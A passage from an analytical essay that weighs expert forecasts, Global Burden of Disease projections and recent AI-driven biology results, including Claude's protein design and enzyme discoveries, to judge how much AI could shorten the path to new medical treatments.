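It is tempting to read the table as a forecast that AI will save more than a million lives a year by 2050. The experts forecast what would happen in each scenario, and anyone who wants a single prediction also has to decide how likely each scenario is. Leaving out the moderate scenario, and treating the two medians as averages, the calculation is:

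expected deaths = P(slow) × 1.65 million + P(rapid) × 0.5 million

Two people can accept all of the panel's forecasts and still expect very different numbers of deaths in 2050, depending on how likely they think slow or rapid progress is. For example, someone who gives slow progress an 80% chance should expect about 1.42 million deaths, nearly twice the roughly 730,000 that someone who gives rapid progress an 80% chance should expect. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

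In the panel's first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the best description at the end of 2030. The average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow, but these shares are not the missing probabilities. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", 28% "slow" and 49% "moderate", they would all be certain that "moderate" would win the vote, and none would see a 23% chance of a rapid world. The Institute revised its wording after readers pointed out the problem, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

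The difference between 1.65 million and 500,000 reflects more than the effect of faster AI. A world in which AI advances rapidly until 2030 probably differs from a slow one in other ways too. For instance, it is less likely to have had a major war or a long recession, either of which would slow AI down and damage health budgets. Panellists imagine these conditions as part of the rapid world, so some of the lives saved are due to peace and better-funded health care.

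Unlikely disasters also have little effect on median forecasts. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance if AI progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow, that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. An expert can therefore see a 10% risk of such a catastrophe and still give 95 years as the central estimate of life expectancy.

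### What the past trend alone would bring

Even LEAP's slow scenario includes some help from AI. The best source for a baseline with no assumption about AI is the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international effort to count deaths and illness. Its forecast, *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (2024), covers 359 diseases and injuries. The researchers first projected income, education, birth rates and 68 risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure. They then estimated deaths from each disease by assuming that past trends, and past links between these factors and health, would continue. Medical progress enters the model only through the general trend over time, so the model can't predict a sudden acceleration.

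On this forecast, global life expectancy rises from 73.6 years in 2022 to 78.2 in 2050, with a 95% range of 75.2 to 80.3. Converting the various forecasts into yearly gains makes them easier to compare:

| Population and period | Years of life expectancy gained per year |
|---|---|
| World, 1990–2019 | 0.27 |
| World, 2022–2050, past trends continue | 0.16 |
| Women in high-income countries, 2022–2050, past trends continue | 0.05 |
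| Men in high-income countries, 2022–2050, past trends continue | 0.09 |
| United States, 1946–2023 | 0.17 |
| United States, 2023–2100, LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08 |
| United States, 2023–2100, LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 0.21 |

The trend is slowing, especially in rich countries, which have already made the easiest gains. In LEAP's slow scenario, life expectancy in the United States rises by about as much each year as the trend implies for high-income countries generally. The panel's experts therefore seem to think that AI that remains an assistant would add little to life expectancy. In the rapid scenario, they expect the United States to make somewhat faster gains than it did after the war, even though the trend now points to much slower ones. This makes their forecast more optimistic than the factor of 1.2 suggests.

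The Global Burden of Disease researchers also estimated how much removing well-known causes of illness could reduce the years of healthy life lost to disease and early death in 2050. Gradually eliminating smoking, poor diet, obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high blood sugar by 2050 would cut the loss by 13%, according to *Forecasts of disease burden through 2050*, a summary from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Clean water, cleaner air, better childhood nutrition and full vaccination would bring the total cut to 15.4%. These changes require no new discoveries, but hardly anyone expects them to happen in full. In the main forecast, the leading causes of lost health in 2050 are heart disease, stroke, diabetes and chronic lung disease. Heart disease is one of the four conditions that Amodei expects to be a thing of the past by 2036.

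The researchers could test their method only on the years 2010 to 2019, so its accuracy over 28 years is unknown. The method would also miss any real break with the past, such as the fast path.

### Forecasts for particular vaccines and tools

Forecasting individual products can avoid some of the vagueness of forecasting "AI progress". *Frontiers in Disease Prevention* (2026), a report by the forecasting platform Metaculus for the funder Coefficient Giving, does this for several ways of preventing disease. Fifteen of the platform's most accurate forecasters took part.

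The most important product is M72, a tuberculosis vaccine now in a Phase III trial with 20,000 participants. Tuberculosis killed 1.23 million people in 2024, and the only existing vaccine, which is over a century old, gives teenagers and adults little protection. In an earlier trial, M72 cut cases by about half. The forecasters' median estimate for the new trial is a 45% reduction, since results usually shrink in larger trials. They expect a first licence around February 2032, with a 28% chance that none is granted before the end of 2039.

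The forecasters' median estimate is that 168 million people will have had the tuberculosis vaccine M72 by 2040, but they also give a 34% chance that fewer than 200,000 will, which would mean it was in effect never rolled out. The trial could fail, or the vaccine could work and still be unavailable. M72 depends on an ingredient that the drug company GSK also uses in its shingles vaccine, which earns about $4 billion a year. GSK has declined to spend the roughly $200 million needed to make enough of the ingredient for M72, which would earn far less. Moving production elsewhere could delay the rollout by two years or more after the vaccine is licensed.

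Gene-drive mosquitoes are a similar case. Researchers alter the insects to spread a chosen trait through the wild population, so that it either collapses or can no longer carry malaria. Scientists first demonstrated the method in a laboratory in 2011. The forecasters consider it essentially ready, but their median date for a first release is April 2036, because regulators who approve a release risk their careers and gain little if it succeeds. The forecasters expect vaccine patches covered in microscopic needles sooner, with a first approval in June 2032.

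Better AI for discovery would do little for any of these, since people have already made the discoveries. If M72 is licensed on the median date, more than half of Amodei's ten years to 2036 will have passed before the rollout starts. But Metaculus asked only about products already in development, so its forecasts don't cover what AI might invent in the meantime or how quickly a much better vaccine could overtake M72.

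### The panel's record so far

None of LEAP's medical forecasts has come due. Its forecasts about AI itself have, in several cases, turned out too low.

The most striking case is in mathematics. The survey that included the drug question also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert put the chance at 10% for the end of 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. In November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line".

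One unlikely event is weak evidence against a forecaster, because things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The question's rules also lowered the forecast. The answer counts as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports a solution and, where the AI's contribution is in doubt, most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that it was essential. Several forecasting panellists gave low numbers because Clay requires at least two years between publication and a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that a proof "had been found and formally verified" but says that mathematicians still have to understand it. The official answer for 2027 could therefore still be "no".

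However, experts have underestimated AI progress in other forecasts too. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a very hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have played a part, but the Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests as well. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that AI would manage software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached 3.1 hours before that survey had closed, and panellists had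 raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact since the previous summer.

If the panel tends to underrate AI, some of its medical forecasts need more correction than others. The life expectancy of 95 years already assumes rapid progress, so faster AI makes that scenario more likely without changing the figure. In mathematics, AI has already gone beyond the slow scenario, in which it rarely solves hard problems in a new way. The forecast that 25% of new drug sales in 2040 will come from AI-discovered drugs doesn't assume a particular speed of AI progress, so it should probably be higher. The forecast for 2030 would need less correction, because most drugs that regulators will approve by then are already in trials.

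How far the error carries over also depends on why the experts made it. Those with low forecasts for the Millennium problems often argued that current AI could not produce "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that researchers would need a new kind of system. The proof counts heavily against that view, and against the expectation that AI will fail in biology for lack of original ideas. The experts who gave low forecasts for drugs relied mostly on other arguments, about slow trials, slow companies and disappointing Phase II results. The speed of a proof is no evidence about how long it will take to get a drug to work in patients, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for real-world results.

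## Why the forecasts have shortened

Forecasts have shortened partly because some speakers changed their claims, and some of those speakers had shares to sell. But the evidence has changed too. AI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than they did in 2022, and AI has started to produce results in laboratory biology. Many people also now think of AI as a researcher that could run a whole project, rather than as a tool for analysing data.

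These changes affect different parts of a forecast. Expecting powerful AI sooner moves up only its arrival date. Laboratory results are mostly evidence about how long the accelerated research after that date will take, because they show how much faster AI makes particular tasks. If AI can also act as a researcher, it could speed up many more tasks, and the research might take fewer years.

### Expectations of human-level AI

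In 2022, a large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. Katja Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, and the median was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses the shift. AI models drafted this review, and staff at the research organisation RAND revised and checked it.

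If most diseases become curable ten years after such machines arrive, the new date moves the expected cures from 2070 to 2057. That is a large change for a single year, but 2057 is still 21 years after Amodei's deadline of 2036. The revision doesn't affect Amodei's 2024 forecast, which is counted from the arrival of powerful AI.

The 13-year shift also deserves less weight because, according to Sarma and colleagues, rewording a question without changing its definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is as much as the whole revision. The surveyed researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median fell from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 median for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues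 take the question about occupations to include the time companies need to put the machines to use, which may explain part of the gap, but the respondents' dates are clearly not precise.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on the growth of computing power are now in the 2030s. On Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025, even for questions that require the AI to control robots.

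LEAP offers a newer comparison, and a smaller revision. In summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists how much AI will have changed society by 2040. They spread their probabilities over the levels of the "Technological Richter Scale", which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, as a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. These are the average levels that each group expected:

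| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. One point is a wide margin on this scale, where it separates credit cards from electricity, but the experts' average rose by only a fifth of a point. The Institute also reports that the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. This is compatible with the small change in the average, because a small shift in someone's probabilities can change which level they consider most likely.

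The spring survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute defined this as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every job that is mainly non-physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. The two answers can be combined roughly:

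0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The experts see about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, three years after Amodei expects the cures. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, allowing for a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Both dates may be somewhat late, because the panel could take a while to agree that AGI had arrived and has tended to underestimate AI. The survey also closed six months before Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

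Someone who relied on surveys alone could reasonably move the date of a medical forecast about a decade earlier. They would reach 2036 only if they also shared the AI companies' view of when powerful AI will arrive, which few of LEAP's experts seem to do.

### From predicting proteins to designing them

Other biologists soon began using AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes in their research. One was Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for turning CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a tool for editing genes. Biologists usually look for related systems by searching for proteins with similar sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. These searches can miss distant relatives that have kept a similar shape even though their sequences have changed a great deal. Doudna's team combined AlphaFold2's predicted shapes with older software and found Cas13 enzymes that sequence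 searches had missed, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute, which she founded.

Her team has since gone from finding enzymes to designing them. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that the researchers used AI to create a new version of TnpB, a small enzyme related to the ones in CRISPR, and showed that it binds and cuts DNA. In both projects, scientists chose the question, ran the software and did the experiments.

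In August 2026, Anthropic reported a project in which the AI ran the software. Claude had to design "minibinders", small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how the work was divided:

- Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote the instructions, which ran to roughly 20,000 words.
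- Claude then worked for 24 or 48 hours without scientific guidance. It decided where on each target a protein should attach, used existing design programs to generate candidates, improved them over several rounds and picked 30 for each target.
- Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they attached.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) worked, and at least one worked for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic puts the typical success rate today at 10% to 15%, but the comparison is loose because most of the 15 targets are standard test cases that researchers know well, and other groups' projects cover a different mix. The comparison is fairer for a protein called RBX1, because Adaptyv Bio had already held a public design competition for it. Claude's success rate on RBX1 was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the human entrants. Claude's top-ranked design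 also attached more tightly than the winner of the 245-entry competition.

Claude did have more computing power than most entrants could afford, up to $10,000 worth for each target. But that cost is falling quickly. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models took just under four weeks to rewrite more than 30 of the open-source programs that biologists use for such work, making them about four times as fast on average. If the whole saving carried over, the cost per target would drop to about $2,500.

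The failures were hard to predict. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein clearly attached to it. Only the weaker of the two Claude models succeeded with TNFα, an inflammation signal that drugs such as Humira block, and Anthropic does not know why. Doctors already treat inflamed guts by blocking TNFα, so a new protein that attaches to it has an obvious use. But the gut drug imagined earlier has a target that nobody has yet tested in patients. Claude could shorten the search for a molecule, but the company would still not know whether blocking that target helps anyone. The tests measured only attachment, which is just the first step towards a medicine, and Anthropic points out that minibinders are not a standard type of drug.

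Whenever chemists make a compound, they have to check that it is the one they wanted and that it is pure. Anthropic's second experiment gave Claude this routine job. Using only a contract laboratory's raw data files and a short request, Claude analysed one sample in 23 minutes and measured its purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. A chemist usually needs half an hour to an hour for this, so Claude saved only a modest amount of labour. It saved much more waiting time, because the laboratory's finished report came four days after the first measurement. One sample is weak evidence, but delays of this kind occur throughout drug research.

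These results should raise estimates of how quickly laboratories can produce molecules to test. They are weaker evidence that cures will come sooner, because earlier improvements in making molecules did not stop the decline Scannell described.

### Two finds from Anthropic's own laboratory

Amodei made his September 2026 forecast as Anthropic announced a possible new gene-editing mechanism. The company had formed a biology research group that spring. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company wanted to see whether general AI models could make discoveries like CRISPR systematically, rather than relying on someone noticing something odd, as biologists mostly had.

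The researchers gave Claude a single instruction, to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions, without human input (Constantin 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). For each task, one copy of Claude planned and did the work and another reviewed it. The copies also set each other new tasks. They sifted about 200,000 groups of enzymes and 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent the researchers 19 reports.

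One copy of Claude made the main find on a detour, while reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. It noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find to the researchers, it worked out how many repeats there were, checked them against systems that biologists already knew and looked through published papers. CRISPR has a similar row of repeats, which biologists first noticed in much the same way.

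Anthropic's scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In another group's published data on a related phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they do something important. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for. The hope that it could edit genes rests on its resemblance to the few known systems that share its features, all of which can cut, copy or paste DNA.

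The find may also be less new than it appeared. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's result matched their work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) adds that the team had studied the enzymes for four years. Claude could still have found the pattern independently. Either way, human scientists had already reached the same enzymes, so the AI's contribution is the time it saved. That could still be a lot if 21.5 hours of searching can replace even part of a four-year project.

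CRISPR's history shows how long the next steps can take. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, others turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. The whole process took 36 years, which happens to be the median time McNamee and colleagues found between the start of research on a target and an approved drug. AI shortened the equivalent of the first step, noticing the repeats.

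In November 2026, Anthropic announced a second result, which went further in the laboratory. Vaults are large, hollow protein shells that float in the cells of people and many other organisms. Biologists discovered them in 1986 and still do not know what they do. Anthropic's team looked for simpler versions in bacteria and phages, hoping these would be easier to study. Phoenix's *Anthropic publishes Claude's biology research results* (2026) describes the project, which took less than four months.

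Claude searched about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the one that forms human vaults. The team selected 44, and Claude helped design the DNA that makes *E. coli* bacteria produce them. Purifying vaults normally takes about three days. Claude suggested separating particles by size and loading the contents of the broken cells straight into the equipment, which cut the time from cells to a microscope-ready sample to about 90 minutes. Claude also processed the microscope images under the researchers' guidance. The first complete model of a vault took 34 hours and the final one about a week. Anthropic estimates that this work normally takes several weeks.

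Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues report in *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules* that eight of the proteins formed vault particles. The one they studied most closely, from a phage, forms a shell of 96 identical parts. It holds about 25% more than a human vault, which has 78 parts. The team built even larger shells by adding segments to the protein. These shells might one day carry drugs or enzymes, but nobody has tried using them that way.

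The structure is confirmed, and Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) presents it as the first of a vault particle found in prokaryotic cells, the simple kind that bacteria have. But the team made these vaults in laboratory *E. coli* and has not shown that the phage or its natural host ever makes them. The purpose of vaults is still a mystery.

Purification time fell from three days to 90 minutes, a factor of 48, but the project as a whole did not speed up that much. Phoenix reports that a faulty plan from Claude for growing cells delayed the work by two weeks. Each quick purification saves a little under three days, so it takes about five of them to make up for that delay. Claude also skipped standard steps in its early image processing and produced a flawed map, which the researchers noticed and corrected. The team probably still saved a lot of time, given how many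 proteins it had to screen. But nobody ran the same project without Claude, so the overall speedup is unknown.

### Models of cells

Choosing the right target depends on knowing how cells behave, and Zuckerberg and Chan have focused on this problem. Steve Quake, then the head of science for their organisations, was still working towards an end-of-century goal when he described the first plans for AI models of cells. In *Exploring new frontiers in AI-driven biomedical research*, he imagined "virtual cells" for every tissue and condition, which would let biologists try an experiment on a computer before doing it in a dish.

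In November 2025, the founders changed "this century" to "much sooner" and expanded these plans. Biohub (2025) promised to increase its computing power tenfold, to 10,000 AI chips, by 2028. It owns the largest collections of single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. It is also building a model of the entire human immune system and has released three new models, one of which predicts how a person's genetic variants change gene activity in different tissues. Biohub believes such systems might eventually deliver "decades of discoveries in months".

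That claim about speed is even bolder than Amodei's, though it concerns discoveries, not treatments. The announcement supports it more with plans and resources than with results. Biohub has since reported a more concrete success. Scientists switched off genes in human skin cells to look for causes of psoriasis, and an AI "novelty filter" then helped them pick surprising targets. In mice, gels aimed at those targets worked as well as a widely used injected treatment. The AI's role was to sort through the results of a large experiment that people had carried out, and patients have not yet tried the gels.

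Whether cell models can replace experiments is a harder question, and an awkward result from 2025 bears on it. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested whether AI models could predict what happens to a cell when scientists alter two of its genes at once. They compared the models with a very simple rule, which adds up the effects of altering each gene alone:

effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B

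*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* reported that none of the seven AI models did better than this sum. The sum assumes that genes never influence each other's effects, which biologists know to be false. A model that cannot beat it has therefore not learned much about these interactions, which are a large part of what makes diseases hard to understand.

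The "not yet" in the title matters because the models were early ones. In the same year the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, reported that its State model did beat simple baselines after training on data from more than 100 million treated cells. If the early models lacked enough data, Biohub's plan is sensible. But even a perfect model of cells in a dish would predict what happens in patients no better than experiments on those cells do. The field is worth watching, but for now cell models are only a weak reason to shorten a forecast.

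### From tool to researcher

The ten-year forecasts depend most on a different argument, which Amodei made in 2024 when he described AI as a virtual biologist. A tool such as AlphaFold speeds up one task. It can predict a protein's shape in minutes, but a biologist still has to choose the protein, plan the experiments and work out what a strange result means. Those tasks then take up nearly all the biologist's time, and a second tool would speed up only one of them. A virtual biologist would do all of them, and a company could run thousands of copies at once, so the number of trained biologists would no longer limit how many ideas people can pursue.

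If this is right, past disappointments with AI tools are poor evidence about the future. JRJ's *Vertex executive chairman calls AI cures in 5 to 10 years nonsense* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports that the roughly 50 AI firms Leiden complained about searched Vertex's data on 10,000 compounds and none produced a working drug. Those firms used AI as a tool to search an existing dataset, whereas an AI working as a researcher could ask for new data.

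The projects described above show how far the change has gone:

| Project | Who chose the question | Who decided what to do next | Who did the laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cas13 enzymes | People | People | People |
| Minibinders | People | Claude, for 24 or 48 hours | Two outside companies |
| CRISPR-like system | People, in one instruction | Claude, for 21.5 hours; then people | Anthropic's scientists |
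| Vaults | People | Claude and people together | Anthropic's scientists |

The third column has changed most. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, Smithsonian Magazine, 2026) called the CRISPR-like find a major advance because the AI made it mostly on its own, though the find's usefulness is unclear. The detour that led to it is probably the best evidence that AI can do more than follow a plan. Still, Claude worked alone for at most two days at a time, and only on computers, whereas the powerful AI Amodei describes would choose its own questions and direct the laboratory for months.

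*Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (Chang, Ondov and colleagues, 2026) also deals with choosing questions. It describes ForeSCITE, a system designed to generate new ideas from the direction in which a field is already moving. ForeSCITE converts about three million published conclusions into points in a mathematical space, where similar conclusions lie close together. It sorts them into 407 topics and finds the direction from older conclusions to newer ones within each topic. It then moves a recent conclusion a little further in that direction and turns the new point back into a sentence, which serves as a hypothesis.

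The team tried this on CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that reprograms a patient's immune cells. ForeSCITE produced 1,465 hypotheses. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated how new they were and gave almost half of them the lowest score. Two cell biologists read the best 240 and judged 37 to be both new and plausible, about one in 40 of the original hypotheses. So the system can produce ideas that experts take seriously, but two experts had to pick them out. Nobody has tested the 37 in a laboratory, and cancer research already had plenty of plausible ideas.

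Chang and colleagues also checked whether the system's new pairings, such as a gene with a disease, appeared in later papers. ForeSCITE's pairings appeared more often than those of five rival methods. This shows that ForeSCITE can predict what scientists will write about, but not that it can predict what they will find to be true. A system that extends existing trends may also be least helpful for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where medicine most needs a new direction.

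### Proofs, experiments and practised hands

AI's most impressive discoveries have come in fields where it can check its own work. Anthropic writes that most recent finds were "in areas where verification is relatively fast", such as mathematics. If the AI gets a step in a proof wrong, it can try again at once.

Biology has a few tasks that come close to this. Whether a small protein attaches to its target is a yes-or-no question that an outside laboratory can answer in weeks, which probably helps explain why protein design has moved fastest. By contrast, no program rejected the flawed vault map, and researchers had to rely on their knowledge of what such a map should look like to see that something was wrong. The question of what the CRISPR-like system does is even more open, because nobody can list the possible answers in advance and each guess needs its own experiment.

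Experts also know many things they have never written down, which AI cannot learn from papers. When a research team used Claude to help diagnose patients with rare diseases, Claude's approach differed a good deal from a doctor's. The team interviewed a specialist, recorded each step of the diagnosis and taught the steps to Claude, which then did well, Anthropic reports. This is encouraging, but someone had to notice the difference first, and similar gaps may exist across medicine's thousands of specialities.

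Manual skill may be harder to pass on. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. Anthropic's vault team, by contrast, consisted of trained scientists who could carry out Claude's suggestions and recognise the bad ones. AI advice may therefore help most when people already have laboratory skills, which would explain both results. If so, beginners with AI advice could not make up for a shortage of trained laboratory staff.

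The researcher argument is therefore the most important reason for shorter forecasts, but also the least tested. If it holds for the whole of biology, the fast path becomes much more plausible, whatever dates the surveys give. So far it holds for stretches of computer work lasting a day or two, which is more than most people would have expected in 2022. It is reasonable to give a much higher probability to rapid progress in basic biology, and a somewhat higher one to cures within ten years of powerful AI, though neither is settled.

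Anthropic's own search for drugs could test the argument further. It targets neglected diseases, which drug companies mostly avoid because they expect little profit. A drug company with a promising candidate would start trials in people. According to R&D World, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of the programme's leaders, did not say what Anthropic would do with any it finds.

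## How much a faster step shortens the whole path

An AI that could do a biologist's work would speed up the laboratory steps of drug development much more than the human trials. How much sooner a treatment reaches patients then depends on how much of the total time each step takes up. When the steps follow one another, their times add up:

total time = (time for step 1 ÷ its speed-up) + (time for step 2 ÷ its speed-up) + ...

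A step that nobody speeds up still takes its full time, so the whole path can never take less time than that step. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who explained in 1967 why each added processor speeds up a program less than the one before.

### A drug begun in 2027

Take a drug that needs 5 years of laboratory and animal work, 7.5 years of human trials and 0.8 years of review. (The trials and review together make up the median of 8.3 years from first trial to approval.)

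| | Before trials | Trials | Review | Total years | Factor | Approval if work begins in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 1 | Spring 2040 |
| Laboratory work ten times as fast | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 1.5 | Late 2035 |
| Trials also take half as long | 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.8 | 5.05 | 2.6 | Early 2032 |

Making the laboratory work ten times as fast saves 4.5 years. Making it instantaneous would save only six months more, so faster laboratory work alone can't make the whole path more than 1.6 times as fast. For the whole path to be ten times as fast, a drug would have to go from idea to approval in 1.33 years. Laboratory work at the faster speed and review at today's speed would take 1.3 years of that, leaving less than two weeks for human trials.

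Amodei's deadline for ending four groups of diseases is late 2036. At today's pace, a drug begun in 2027 would miss it by more than three years. If laboratory work were ten times faster, that drug would arrive about a year early, but one begun in 2029 would still be too late. If trials also took half as long, companies could begin a drug as late as 2031 and meet the deadline.

The factor is larger if the path includes the basic biology done before the drug project. Research on a drug's target typically begins 36 years before approval, and 28 of those years pass before the first human trial. Cutting the 28 years to 2.8 would shorten the total to about 11 years, a factor of 3.3.

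### Projects that end in the laboratory

Research that needs no human trials could speed up much more. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a project into time that AI can compress and time that it can't, such as the wait for cells to grow. Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work and 3 months of biological waiting. They assume that very advanced AI does the mental work 100 times as fast and the laboratory work 25 times as fast:

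24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 3.6 months

This is a tenfold speed-up. Waiting, which took up 8% of the original project, now takes up 83%. If robots have not improved and only the mental work gets faster, the project takes about a year, which is a threefold speed-up.

Hebenstreit and colleagues took these speed-ups from the upper range of published cases, and they estimated the effect of current AI at about twofold. Some of the speed-ups come partly from running experiments in parallel. In one case, an automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days. A chemist would need about half a day for each, so the system was roughly 43 times as fast. But it handled 16 samples at once, so working faster and running overnight account for a factor of only 2.7. A chemist who needs each result before planning the next experiment would gain no more than that.

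The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which lasted six years on average. Seven of them thought the assumed speed-ups were too high for running experiments and coming up with hypotheses. They found large gains more believable for writing papers and getting ethics approval.

### One delay, then many more treatments

Amdahl's law describes how soon one job gets done. In 1988 John Gustafson countered that with more processors, people can take on more work in the same time, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his argument to AI agents. In medicine, each new treatment can still take a long time to develop while the number of new treatments each year rises tenfold.

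Suppose that AI produces ten times as many good candidates every year, starting now, and that companies can test them all. Until the first of these candidates reach patients, progress continues at its ordinary pace, thanks to drugs already in development. After that it is ten times as fast:

years' worth of progress = latency + 10 × (years elapsed − latency)

| Latency | Progress reaching patients in the first ten years | Wait for 50 years' worth |
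|---|---|---|
| 13.3 years (today) | 10 years' worth | 17 years |
| 8.8 years (faster laboratory work) | 21 years' worth | 13 years |
| 5.05 years (trials halved too) | 55 years' worth | 9.5 years |
| 1 year (Amodei's figure for very effective drugs) | 91 years' worth | 6 years |

At today's latency, patients would notice nothing unusual for 13 years, and then 50 years' worth of progress would be complete within the next four. Slow trials alone would therefore delay the fast path by several years but would not stretch it to a century. This is the best argument against treating Amdahl's law as proof that AI can't change medicine quickly.

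The calculation assumes that trial capacity also grows tenfold, and so far there is little sign of that. Liu writes in *Uneven Frontiers* that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled over the past decade while approvals stayed at around 50 a year. He heads Formation Bio, whose strategy depends on trials being the bottleneck, so he has an interest in making this point. Some of the extra candidates may still be in trials, but many duplicate each other. Two decades ago companies developed two or three drugs for a typical attractive target, and now they develop seven or eight. In 2025 they had more than 100 programmes each for PD-1, a target in cancer treatment, and GLP-1, the hormone that the new weight-loss drugs imitate. With so many similar drugs in development, one more adds little to medical progress even if it works.

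Better candidates would help more than extra ones. At the success rates given earlier, 50 approvals require about 630 candidates entering Phase I, of which about 95 go on to Phase III. At those rates, 500 approvals would require ten times as many candidates in each phase. If AI chose so well that no candidate failed, 500 candidates would be enough. That would mean fewer Phase I trials than today, but more than five times as many Phase III trials, which are the largest and most expensive.

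Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, shows how the cost of trials can hold back drug development even when companies know how to find drugs that work. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, notes that researchers have an unusually reliable rat model of the disease, and that 83.7% of Phase III trials for it succeed, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage development, because few companies are willing to pay for the trials. Fractures are rare, so a Phase III trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

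According to survey data in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), the number of new drug programmes could rise by more than 10% in three to five years, so the industry's own plans are also far from tenfold growth.

### Amodei's argument for a factor of ten

Amodei's forecast is mainly about throughput. In Amodei's view, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools that work on many problems, such as gene editing, better microscopes and mRNA vaccines. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, for several reasons:

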